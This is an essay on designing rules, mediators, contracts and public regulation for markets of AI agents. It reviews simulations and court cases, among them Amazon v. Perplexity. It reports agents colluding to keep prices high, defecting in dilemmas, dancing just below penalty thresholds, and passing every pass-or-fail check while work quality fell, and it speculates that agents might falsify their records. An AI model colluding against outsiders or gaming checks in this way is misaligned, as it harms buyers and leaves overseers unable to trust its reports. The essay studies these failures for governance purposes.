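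| Second user's choice | First user picks strong | First user picks cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.91 and 4.23 | 4.84 and 2.24 |
| Cheap | 3.41 and 4.81 | 4.62 and 3.85 |
| Strong with tool | 2.82 and 4.64 | 4.05 and 2.36 |
| Cheap with tool | 2.51 and 5.04 | 3.90 and 3.90 |

Whatever the other user does, the first user does better with the cheap model, and the second does better with the cheap model and the tool. In equilibrium they get 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, for a total of 8.14.

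If the platform bans the tool, both users still choose cheap models, and the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. The first user gains 0.72, but the second drops from 3.90 to 3.85, so the ban is not a Pareto improvement. It would become one if the first user paid the second 0.10. The ban raises the total because the tool costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the value of the contract. Without a ban, the second user buys the tool anyway because it shifts about 8% of that value to them.

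Madmon and Tennenholtz count only the two users, which affects the result. Suppose the platform sells the tool and can run it almost for free. The 0.91 is then the platform's income. With the platform included, the total is 8.71 at the equilibrium with the tool, and the ban lowers it to 8.47.

A ban works like a very high fee, but a small fee can be enough. If the platform charged 0.10 for using the tool, the second user would get 3.80 with it and 3.85 without it, so they would stop using it. Unlike a ban, a fee leaves the tool available to anyone who values it more.

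### Promises, signals and hints

In some games a good equilibrium already exists and the users only need help to reach it. Suppose two users each choose whether their agent will communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, they get 5 and 3. If both choose the structured format, they get 3 and 5. If they differ, each loses 2. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both users choose at random and their choices differ slightly more than half the time, so their combined payoff averages 1.83 instead of 8.

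A mediator can solve this problem without spending anything. It promises a bonus of 8 to any user who chooses language when the other chooses the structured format. That user would then get 6 instead of losing 2, so language becomes the better choice for each user whatever the other does. Both therefore choose it, and the mediator never pays the bonus. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2003 that such promises can secure any equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random.

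The promise works only if users believe that the mediator could pay, and it costs the mediator nothing only because the desired outcome was already an equilibrium. To keep the two bargaining users on strong models without the tool, a mediator would actually have to pay the first at least 0.93 and the second at least 0.81, every time. Large enough fines for choosing anything else would achieve the same at no cost to the mediator, but the mediator would need the power to collect them.

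The promised bonus leads to an outcome that favours the first user. The mediator could be fairer by tossing a coin to decide whether to recommend language to both users or the structured format to both. Each user then gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation, because they lose 2 if they clash. However, shared signals can't help when one option is better for a user whatever the others do, as with the tool.

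Mediators can also control what participants know. In another of the paper's examples, several developers choose how adventurous their agents should be. Each wants to match the users' taste, which only the platform knows. The platform wants the agents to suit that taste on average but also to differ from one another. If it revealed the true taste, every developer would choose the same setting, so it sends each one a private hint containing an error, and the errors cancel across developers. If the true taste is 1, on a scale where 0 is typical, two developers might receive hints of 0.8 and 0.2. Each does best to follow its hint because the platform has scaled the hints to allow for their errors.

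With two developers and a fairly strong preference for variety, the formula in the paper gives an average squared error of 0.5. The error would be 1 if the platform told the developers nothing and 0 if it told them the truth. The platform gets the variety it wants by withholding information the developers would have liked. Whether that benefits society depends on why the platform wants variety.

### A test on bargaining data

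Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested their approach on results from a benchmark in which language models bargain in dozens of simulated markets. Two users, Alice and Bob, each pick one of 13 models, and their payoffs are the models' average results against each other. Without a mediator, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their combined payoff is about 0.073.

The first remedy restricted both users to Google's Gemini models, which raised welfare by 11.26%. The mediator also had to exclude an old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, because allowing it creates a second equilibrium in which both users choose it and end up worse off than with no restriction. A platform could therefore do harm by misjudging a single model.

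The second remedy keeps all 13 models available. The platform recommends a pair of models, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, and gives vouchers when both users follow the recommendation. Welfare rises by 29.6%, to 0.0952. The vouchers cost the platform about 0.0073 on average, a tenth of the original welfare, and deducting that cost leaves a gain of about 20%. This figure is cautious because the users receive what the platform pays.

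These percentages show what is possible when the mediator knows every payoff in advance. The models are several generations old, and nobody tested whether real users would follow the recommendations. Welfare is again only the sum of Alice's and Bob's payoffs. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a mediator's rules may harm outsiders, such as suppliers whose models and tools the mediator discourages. They suggest including these outsiders as players in the game.

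### Agents that can read or bind one another

Agents can sometimes reach a better outcome without an outside mediator if each can see how the other will decide. Tennenholtz proposed this in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the game with two sellers, both firms could submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, charge the high price. Otherwise, charge the low price.*

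The programs match, so both charge the high price and each firm earns 3. A firm that submits a different program faces a low price and earns at most 2. High prices are now an equilibrium even though the firms meet only once, and the buyers gain 2 instead of 6.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because one extra space would break the match. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues showed in 2014 that differently written programs can cooperate if each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. Language models are harder to use this way because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet read like a program. Each firm would also need assurance that its rival is running the program it submitted.

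Agents can also agree on a contract or hand their decisions to a shared mediator. CoopEval, a set of tests by Tewolde and colleagues, adds these options to the four one-round dilemmas in which recent models almost always defected. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

- A contract could make anyone who defects against a cooperator pay that player 2. A lone defector then keeps only 1, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.
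- A mediator could cooperate on behalf of both players if both hand over their decision, and defect for a player who does so alone. Handing over the decision is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player does the same.

The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. Payoffs again run from 0% when every agent defects to 100% when every agent cooperates. The last column shows payoffs after simulated users had switched to the models that earned the most.

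| Added rule | Average payoff | After users switched models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with long chains of past dealings visible | 23% | Not calculated |
| New partners, with only the partner's own record visible | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

These results are the strongest argument for mechanism design. Competition between models drove out the cooperative GPT-4o when there were no added rules, but it led to almost full cooperation under a contract, a mediator or repeated play, because cooperating had become the most profitable choice. Such rules should therefore be more reliable than generosity as agents become more capable.

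All the rules can sustain cooperation in theory, although reputation is guaranteed to do so only with the longer histories. In practice, reputation worked badly. The agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, so a good record brought little reward. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a proof that a rule can sustain cooperation to conclude that it will do so with real agents.

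The gains from contracts were also unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 45%. As in Anthropic's market, users with weaker agents would benefit less.

The experiment's software carried out every contract automatically, and the results counted only the players' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion against everyone else. The two sellers could agree that whoever undercuts the other must pay 3. A price cut would then bring in 2 instead of 5, so prices would stay high. Courts generally refuse to enforce such contracts between competitors, but software could enforce them by moving the money automatically.

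### Do written rules work without penalties?

*Institutional AI* tested rules against collusion in simulated markets where two firms each decide how much of two products to make. Firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one product and faces little competition. The experiment used three models in six pairings, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. The first had no rules, and the second included a written ban on collusion in the prompt. In the third, a program watched the market and imposed penalties according to a "governance graph", a public chart of each firm's possible standings and what moves it between them. A firm could go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and return to good standing by competing again. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%.

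| Condition | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Governance graph | 1.8 | 6% |

The reasoning behind the penalties is that collusion stops paying when

p × S ≥ G,

where G is the extra profit from colluding, p is the chance of a penalty and S is its size. If collusion brings in 300 euros and the chance of a penalty is one in two, the penalty must be at least 600 euros. A companion theory paper, also called *Institutional AI*, favours this approach because it doesn't depend on what the agents' internal goals are.

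The improvement is large and appeared in all six pairings, but it may overstate the benefit to buyers. The program based its penalties partly on how concentrated production was and how far each firm specialised, and the collusion score uses the same two measures. The score doesn't include prices, so agents could lower it without making buyers much better off. The penalties also didn't fully deter the firms, since the program issued 427 fines over the 90 runs and at least one warning or penalty in 81 of them. The firms' profits fell by 16%, but some of that fall comes from the fines.

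The written ban's failure seems to conflict with Keppo and colleagues' finding that telling agents to avoid collusion cut prices almost to cost. Both experiments used GPT-5 mini, so the model alone does not explain the difference. In the market with quantities, the ban raised that model's collusion score from 2.9 to 3.6. The two markets and prompts differed in many ways, and Keppo's result comes from only a few runs. A sentence in a prompt can evidently have a large effect, but a regulator could not predict how large, or even whether it would increase or reduce collusion.

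Written rules did work in the simulated building projects of Kumar and colleagues, who call their lists of rules constitutions. To find the best rules, they evolved three groups of ten constitutions in parallel for up to 30 rounds. They tested each constitution in two simulations, chose mostly the top scorers to revise, and regularly copied the best fifth of each group to the others.

The search gradually replaced general principles with specific instructions. One of the most useful was to deposit materials immediately, before exploring or sending messages. Social actions such as messages made up 62% of the agents' actions under the rule to be helpful, harmless and honest, but less than 1% under the best constitution. Agents under the best constitution also completed three times as much of the projects.

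These rules needed no penalties of their own because the program already eliminated the agents that had deposited the least. An agent that deposited quickly therefore helped both the projects and itself. By contrast, firms had to give up profit to obey the ban on collusion. That difference probably explains much of why the constitutions worked and the ban didn't. The constitutions also applied to every agent, whereas in a real market each user can write a different prompt.

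### When strict rules cost more than they save

Penalties can also do more harm than good. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) presents SWARM, a simulation in which honest, opportunistic and malicious agents deal with one another under adjustable rules. SWARM estimates the probability that each deal is harmful instead of labelling it safe or unsafe. Under strict rules, including a tax, random audits and a temporary freeze for harmful agents, welfare was 40% lower than with no rules, yet 30% of accepted deals were harmful in both cases.

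That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the strict scenario also had more bad agents and different payoffs. The strict rules may still have prevented harm. The tests that changed only one rule at a time are more informative. The next table shows the results of varying how harmful an agent's deals must be before the rules freeze that agent.

| Harm level that triggers a freeze | Harmful share of accepted deals | Welfare |
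|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.5% | 38 |
| 35% | 30.0% | 109 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 144 |
| 65% | 32.7% | 147 |

Lowering the trigger from 65% to 35% made deals slightly safer but reduced welfare by about a quarter. Lowering it further to 20% eliminated most of the remaining welfare and made the average deal more harmful. A higher tax on deals also reduced welfare without making deals safer, and more frequent audits made almost no difference. But strict rules reduced the number of deals, so they could reduce the total harm even when the harmful share stayed the same.

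When the simulation's charge for harm to outsiders rose from zero to its maximum, welfare fell from 262 to −67, while the harmful share stayed at 31.5%. Two features of the simulation explain this, so it isn't a strong argument against such charges. Most of the agents follow fixed scripts, so they can't respond to a charge by behaving better. And when there is no charge, the welfare figure excludes all harm to outsiders.

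Both agents in a deal pay the charge, so together they pay for the harm exactly once at half the maximum rate and twice at the full rate. Welfare at the half rate is 97, which is a better estimate of what the deals were worth to society, whether or not anyone charged for the harm. In a separate simulation where agents could adjust which deals they accepted, harm fell by 34% and much of the lost welfare returned. Aiersilan and Savitt accept that their scripted agents are a serious limitation. The results show that badly set rules can reduce welfare, but not how adaptive agents would respond.

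### Good rules can leave bad equilibria in place

A new rule often creates a good equilibrium without removing the bad ones. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all their rules. For example, if nobody else uses the mediator in their prisoner's dilemma, an agent that lets the mediator decide for it gets a payoff of 1, the same as if it had defected. So the agents can all keep ignoring a mediator that would benefit them all.

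Agents can also fail because each one aims for a different good equilibrium. Suppose one developer trains its agents to insist on ordinary language and another trains its own to insist on the structured format. Agents from the same developer work perfectly together, but when the two kinds meet, both users lose 2. Testing each developer's agents separately would not reveal this failure.

Getting agents to settle on a particular equilibrium may be the easiest problem with rules for a mediator to solve. A public recommendation can be enough when everyone prefers to match the others. When it isn't enough, promised payments can secure the chosen equilibrium. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest such promises as an alternative to removing Gemini 1.5 Flash from the menu of models. But a mediator that can choose any equilibrium can also choose one that favours some users over others, so it needs a standard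 of fairness.

### What users keep to themselves

The mediators in these examples know what each outcome is worth to each user. In most real deals they don't, and users have reasons to mislead them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can fully overcome this problem when one buyer and one seller each know only their own value for an item, and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If both act in their own interest, no set of rules can meet all three of these conditions:

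- They trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Both take part voluntarily and expect not to lose.
- Nobody else has to add money.

Suppose a seller would accept $30 for a bike and a buyer would pay $80. Under one possible rule, the buyer pays the seller's stated minimum and the seller receives the buyer's stated maximum. Neither can gain by lying, because each person's statement affects only whether they trade, not the price that person pays or receives. But the buyer pays $30 and the seller receives $80, so someone else has to add $50, which is the entire surplus from the trade.

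Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals must fail. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible rules let them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. That blocks 44% of worthwhile deals, but most of those are small, so the loss is only about 16% of the possible gains.

Smarter agents do not remove this limit, and neither does a mediator that keeps every secret, because users can lie to either. A mediator could do better if it could verify values independently, for instance from a user's past purchases, but users would then have a reason to hide or distort those records. Having more traders helps much more, since Aldo Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Steven Williams showed in 1994 that in a simple auction market the loss shrinks rapidly as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The problem is therefore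 most serious when two parties can deal only with each other, like a patient and the hospital that has already treated her.

### Evasion, and mediators with their own interests

Agents may obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. SWARM includes "threshold dancers", which behave just well enough to avoid a freeze. In the scenario with three of them, 35% of accepted deals were harmful, compared with 30% in the scenario without rules. In another test, an agent cut its costs by 98% and the quality of its work declined, but it still passed every pass-or-fail check. SWARM's continuous measures detected the decline, but agents could learn to game those too if penalties depended on them.

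Evasion also raises the penalty needed to deter collusion. If firms learn to hide half of the cases that a monitor used to catch, the penalty must double to have the same effect. But monitors make mistakes, and an honest firm might leave the market rather than risk a very large penalty it doesn't deserve. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents may learn to game its fixed thresholds and calls for adversarial tests of the rules before anyone relies on them.

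A mediator may also choose rules that serve itself. The platform that sends noisy hints to developers maximises its own objective, which may not match anyone else's. A platform that sells a market-price tool has little reason to ban it, even when the tool leaves its users worse off. Allowing only Gemini models raised welfare in the bargaining data, but it would also exclude Google's competitors. If Google ran the bargaining platform, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had chosen the rule for its users' benefit or its own.

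Publishing the rules would help with part of this problem. The governance graph in *Institutional AI* is public, and the system keeps a permanent log of every penalty, so an outsider with access to the log could check whether the mediator had followed its rules. The outsider would also need the payoff data and the freedom to test alternatives to find out whether different rules would have served users better, and platforms usually don't give outsiders either.

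## Should public authorities set the rules?

Platforms often have the power to set rules for agents, but they answer mainly to their shareholders and customers. A public authority, such as a legislature, a regulator or a court, answers at least in principle to everyone the agents affect. The argument for letting it set the rules rests on four premises:

1. Firms build agents for the users who pay for them.
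2. Third parties don't pay, so no firm earns anything by protecting them.
3. No single firm can change the equilibrium alone.
4. Platforms could change it, but they profit from it.

If all four premises are true, nobody in the market has both the power and a reason to protect third parties. The argument also needs a fifth premise, that a public authority would do better, but its supporters often leave this unstated.

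### Are the premises true?

Firms build agents mainly for paying users, but they also train models to refuse some harmful requests, partly because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, written with Harry Law, Bariach (2026) uses a fishing fleet to explain why such restraint may not last. A hundred boats hear over the radio that whales are nearby. Ninety turn back without a catch, while ten carry on and return with one. Next time, fewer captains may turn back. The cooperative GPT-4o disappeared from the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues in much the same way.

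Third parties rarely pay to stop harm from other people's deals today, but AI agents could make such payments practical. Coase argued in 1960 that people can sometimes remove a harm by bargaining. Suppose a courier firm earns 100 euros a week from night deliveries that cost 50 neighbours 3 euros' worth of sleep each, or 150 in total. If each neighbour's agent paid the firm 2.40 to stop, the firm would receive 120, and both the firm and the neighbours would be better off. Agents might negotiate such a deal even though the sums are too small for most people to bother.

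However, a neighbour who refused to pay would sleep just as well, since the other 49 would still pay 117.60 between them. Each agent therefore has a reason to understate how much its user minds the noise. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, under fairly general conditions, such voluntary agreements almost always fail in large groups. If the neighbours had a legal right to quiet, they would not have to pay, because the firm would not spend 150 to keep a profit of 100. So even this private solution depends on rights that a public authority has already assigned.

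A single firm's ability to change the equilibrium depends on its size. Tomašev and colleagues argue that no single actor controls how closely agent markets are tied to the rest of the economy, and cite a 1973 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's best-known example, ice hockey players went without helmets to avoid a small disadvantage, although many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

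A large firm may be able to improve an outcome that a single player cannot. On Pigou's two roads, all 1,000 drivers end up travelling for an hour. If 600 of them use the same navigation app, it can send 300 to the wide road. Those 300 still take an hour, but everyone else now takes 42 minutes. If the app's users take turns on the wide road, they average 51 minutes. However, a driver who deletes the app takes 42 minutes every day, so users may leave until the app can no longer help anyone. To fix such a problem, a firm has to be large and hard to leave, which also makes it able to exploit its users.

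The claim that platforms profit from bad equilibria is only partly true. A marketplace that takes 15% of each sale benefits from high revenue, which isn't the same as high profits for sellers. In the simulated market that most pricing studies use, revenue peaks at a price of about 1.73, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. If we ignore any effect of the commission on sellers' prices, the marketplace would have reason to stop sellers from charging more than 1.73, but no reason to push prices back down to 1.47.

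When the price rises from 1.47 to 1.73, the marketplace earns about 1.4 more per 100 potential buyers, while the buyers lose about 23. A marketplace that feared losing shoppers to a rival site would gladly give up the 1.4, so the premise is most convincing for platforms that people can't easily leave.

### Amazon and Perplexity

A court case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell why a platform restricts agents. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of entering customers' accounts covertly, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs"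 to see its advertising.

Both explanations are plausible. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that ignores advertisements threatens that income. But agents can also make expensive mistakes with people's accounts, and Bansal and colleagues found that sellers can manipulate the weaker agents. A rule that keeps out every outside agent would protect both Amazon's advertising income and its customers from these risks.

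On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she found "strong evidence" of a breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, because Perplexity had continued to access the systems after Amazon told it in writing to stop. The appeals court suspended the ban while it considered the case.

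On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the decision depended on how Comet works. The shopper's own browser communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the shopper, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It also feared that a broader reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

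An appeals court sided against Amazon and lifted a ban on Perplexity, saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). But the case continues. On 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

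The court limited its August ruling to the evidence it had, so a differently built agent might get a different result. The ruling doesn't give agents a right to shop on Amazon, and Mondaq notes that platforms can still restrict agents through their terms of service and by technical means. Amazon can therefore keep setting terms for agents without having to show that those terms benefit shoppers or sellers. A legislature could ask for evidence of those benefits, but a court applying a 1986 hacking law has little reason to.

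### What public rules could contain

Hadfield and Koh begin with identity. Markets have long depended on knowing who is trading. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract, and companies today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued there. AI agents have no comparable system, and Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to build one.

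Public authorities could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. This would depart from existing law, which rarely holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Existing law also usually binds a person only to what an agent had, or appeared to have, authority to do, but that limit excludes little if the agent was simply told to make a million dollars.

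The other way is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation. It could then sue and be sued in its own name, and would need assets that a court could seize. If those assets are small, the owner can profit from deals that harm society. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 euros and considers a deal that earns 600 nine times out of ten but otherwise causes 50,000 worth of damage. On average, society loses 4,460 euros while the owner gains 440, because a court can take no more than the agent's 1,000. Legal personhood would encourage reckless agents unless the law also required large reserves or insurance.

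A register could also record how agents have behaved. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. Long records help others avoid bad partners, but they can also lead everyone to choose the few agents with the longest good histories, so newcomers never get a chance. Agents might also learn to erase or falsify their records. And the owner of a blacklisted agent can start an identical copy under a new name, so records would have to be tied to the owner or the model as well as the individual agent.

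Licensing would go further than registration. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure might need special training and testing, much as doctors and lawyers need a licence. Governments might also confine some agents to approved platforms that can monitor them. Hadfield and Koh raise these as options to study and do not say which would be worthwhile.

Tomašev and colleagues want societies to design markets for agents before such markets emerge by accident. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade. If a sandbox economy is tightly connected to the human economy, a crash among agents can spread to people's savings. A separate currency for agents would provide some insulation, because whoever oversees its exchange for ordinary money could slow the crash. But a completely sealed market would be useless, so designers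 have to choose how much risk to allow.

The paper's proposed markets would rely on digital certificates. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller's agent has completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent would check the marketplace's signature before trading. Regulators could revoke the certificates of agents that break the rules, and might make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company could end up running such a market, so the choice of who issues the certificates affects who holds power and is not only a technical decision.

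Bariach and Law argue that the environment needs as much investment as the agents in it. They reason that any open environment will contain some agents with different values, or with none, however carefully most developers train theirs, so the environment must be able to withstand bad behaviour. In the fishing story, that means a harbourmaster and fines, so that the ninety captains who turn back don't lose out. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to inspect every model.

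Baronchelli worries more about who would hold all this power. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He prefers to divide the powers among several institutions, as markets already do, rather than give them to a single sovereign, which was Hobbes's remedy for disorder. On a stock market, the exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate and a court can award damages. He proposes judging any arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

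A tenant facing a high rent shows how demanding that test is. If every landlord in her city uses a pricing agent, her own landlord can truthfully say that he charges the going rate, and the software company can say that each client sets its own rent. Registration would not help her, because she already knows who owns her flat and may know which software he uses. She needs an authority that can look at the whole rental market and change how it works.

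### The case against public rules

Critics of public rules can accept all four premises and still reject the fifth. They can also point out that people often fix bad equilibria without a government. The National Hockey League solved its helmet problem in 1979 by requiring new players to wear helmets. Medieval merchants enforced contracts across borders by keeping records and refusing to trade with cheats. Hadfield and Koh acknowledge that private solutions like these contributed significantly to the growth of trade before regulatory states existed.

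The phantom bookings in the story by Trivedi and colleagues might not last long either. If restaurants charged a deposit of 10 euros per table, an assistant that booked four tables to be sure of one would forfeit 30 euros. Few diners would pay that much to be sure of a table, so most assistants would stop making extra bookings. Restaurants could introduce deposits within a week, long before a legislature could agree on how to define a phantom booking. High prices can also fall without regulation, because they attract new sellers.

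Users of a shared resource can sometimes govern themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, ended fights over the best fishing spots. Each year they listed the eligible fishers and the spots, drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and a crew would notice if another boat took its turn. Ostrom's successful cases had clear limits on who could take part, and users could watch one another. A members-only marketplace for agents could have both features, which the open internet lacks.

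Another objection is that regulators may not know enough to set good rules. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody can gather all the facts that prices reflect, because those facts are scattered among millions of people. A regulator may not know sellers' costs or how strict a rule should be, and the simulations by Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that a badly set threshold can do great harm. Tomašev and colleagues report similar criticism of "mission economies", in which governments steer markets toward a social goal. Critics say officials tend to overrate top-down control, pick winners and cause side effects they didn't foresee.

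Regulators may also end up serving the firms they regulate. In the United States, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided from 1938 to 1978 which airlines could fly between states and what fares they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines, and approved none. Fares on flights within California, which the Board didn't control, were often about half those on interstate flights of similar length.

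Rules for agents could protect established firms in the same way. If a licence costs 200,000 euros, a developer with ten million users pays 2 cents per user, while one with 10,000 users pays 20 euros per user, so the large developer might reasonably lobby for the licence. Early rules could also tie developers to early designs. For example, a law that required a person to approve every purchase might work well for the agents of 2026 but make those of 2030 useless.

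Platforms learn faster than regulators. A marketplace can test a new fee on 1% of its users on Monday and withdraw it on Tuesday. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) favour public oversight but concede that manual checks and periodic reviews can't keep up with agents. They propose building public institutions that use their own technology to supervise agents continuously. A critic might reply that platforms already have such technology and that governments would take years to acquire it.

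*Governing Hyperobjects* makes a more sweeping objection, that the usual kind of regulation cannot contain AI. Such regulation identifies a particular market failure, such as an externality, and corrects it with a measure like a tax or a liability rule. The paper argues that AI is a "hyperobject", the philosopher Timothy Morton's term for things so spread out in time and space that nobody can grasp them whole. But a rule can improve one market without containing AI as a whole. Ordinary regulation has achieved something even against global warming, Morton's best-known hyperobject. In the sectors covered by the European Union's carbon market, emissions in 2024 were about half their 2005 level, although cheaper wind and solar power also contributed.

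The objection that authorities know too little is strong against detailed rules but much weaker against simple ones. An authority can forbid competing shops from sharing confidential prices without knowing what headphones cost. Platforms learn quickly about what they measure, but that is mostly sales. A rental platform has no data on how well a holiday flat's neighbours sleep, and wouldn't earn anything by collecting it.

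The case for public rules therefore depends largely on whether the people harmed can take their business elsewhere. Diners and restaurants can, so they will probably find a remedy faster than a regulator could. The patient disputing her hospital bill has no such option, nor do the courier firm's neighbours, who were never its customers.

### Could private firms do the regulating?

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a middle course called regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed. Hadfield and Koh mention regulatory markets as one answer to who should license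 agents.

For example, a government might require that no more than 20 in a million purchases by agents lead to a justified complaint. One regulator might test agents in simulated markets before approving them. Another might monitor real purchases and suspend agents that cause trouble. Neither method would have to be written into law, so regulators could change both as agents changed. The proposal lets the government choose the goals and leaves the methods to people with the knowledge and speed that governments lack. English law already has a similar structure for lawyers, in which a public board oversees the professional bodies that regulate them.

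The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid private agencies to rate their securities and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. Many securities with the highest rating later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark argue that the government must check outcomes itself and be willing to revoke regulators' licences. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators, so it matters that somebody independent does this checking.

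Letting each company choose its regulator creates another problem when agents interact. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may answer to different regulators and follow all their rules, yet prices across the market may still rise. Neither regulator would have failed by its own standard. A government could instead license a single regulator for each market. That regulator could monitor the whole market, but it would have no competitors to hold it accountable.

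Regulatory markets also need measurable outcomes. Complaints are easy to count, but users often don't notice a bad deal, and third parties may not know that an agent caused their trouble. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for fraud and unauthorised purchases than for high prices or unequal bargaining.

### What existing law already covers

Competition law is the oldest set of public rules that applies to pricing agents, and it mostly targets agreements. American federal law prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", meaning cooperation that falls short of a formal agreement, and British law is very similar. All three systems allow a seller to watch its rivals' public prices and respond to them.

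An agreement between competitors not to undercut each other is illegal even if software carries it out. In 2016, the British competition authority fined a company that sold posters on Amazon, because it and a rival had made such an agreement and set their repricing programs accordingly. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for what its pricing algorithm does, just as it is for what an employee does.

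Authorities can also act when competitors share a vendor. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, claiming that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and leases, which it used to advise their competitors. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage's software would no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and could be trained on such data only if it was at least a year old. A monitor would check that the company complied. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

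The case supports both sides of the argument about public rules. It shows that a public authority can change how a widely used pricing system works without calculating the correct rent for any flat. But after journalists described the practice in October 2022, tenants waited three years for even a proposed remedy.

Two American states have passed their own laws on pricing algorithms. Since January 2026, California has prohibited companies from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. The term covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices, even if the data are public. The law also makes it easier to bring such cases to court. But a plaintiff still has to prove an agreement or coercion, so two shops that independently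 asked the same language model to set their prices would probably not break the law.

New York went further, but only for housing. Since December 2025, it has been illegal for landlords there to knowingly or recklessly set rents by following software that combines data from several landlords to recommend prices. Prosecutors don't need separate evidence that the landlords agreed on anything. Another New York law requires most businesses to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This notice could help people whose weak agents get them worse terms, though it doesn't show what anyone else paid.

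None of these laws clearly covers the outcome that worries economists most, in which separate agents keep prices high without exchanging confidential data, as Fish and colleagues' agents did. Even if such agents punished price cuts, the sellers using them would not have agreed on anything.

Britain's competition authority can reach such cases because, after a market investigation, it can order changes even if nobody has broken the law. Germany gave its authority a comparable power in 2023. In 2014, the British authority's predecessor concluded that the largest cement producers were coordinating tacitly. It ordered one of them to sell a plant, delayed the publication of market data and banned the letters in which producers announced price rises to all their customers. An authority could use the same power to limit what pricing agents see of one another. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues,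 limiting this cut the price increase by about half. But the cement inquiry took two years, and a market of agents could change completely in that time.

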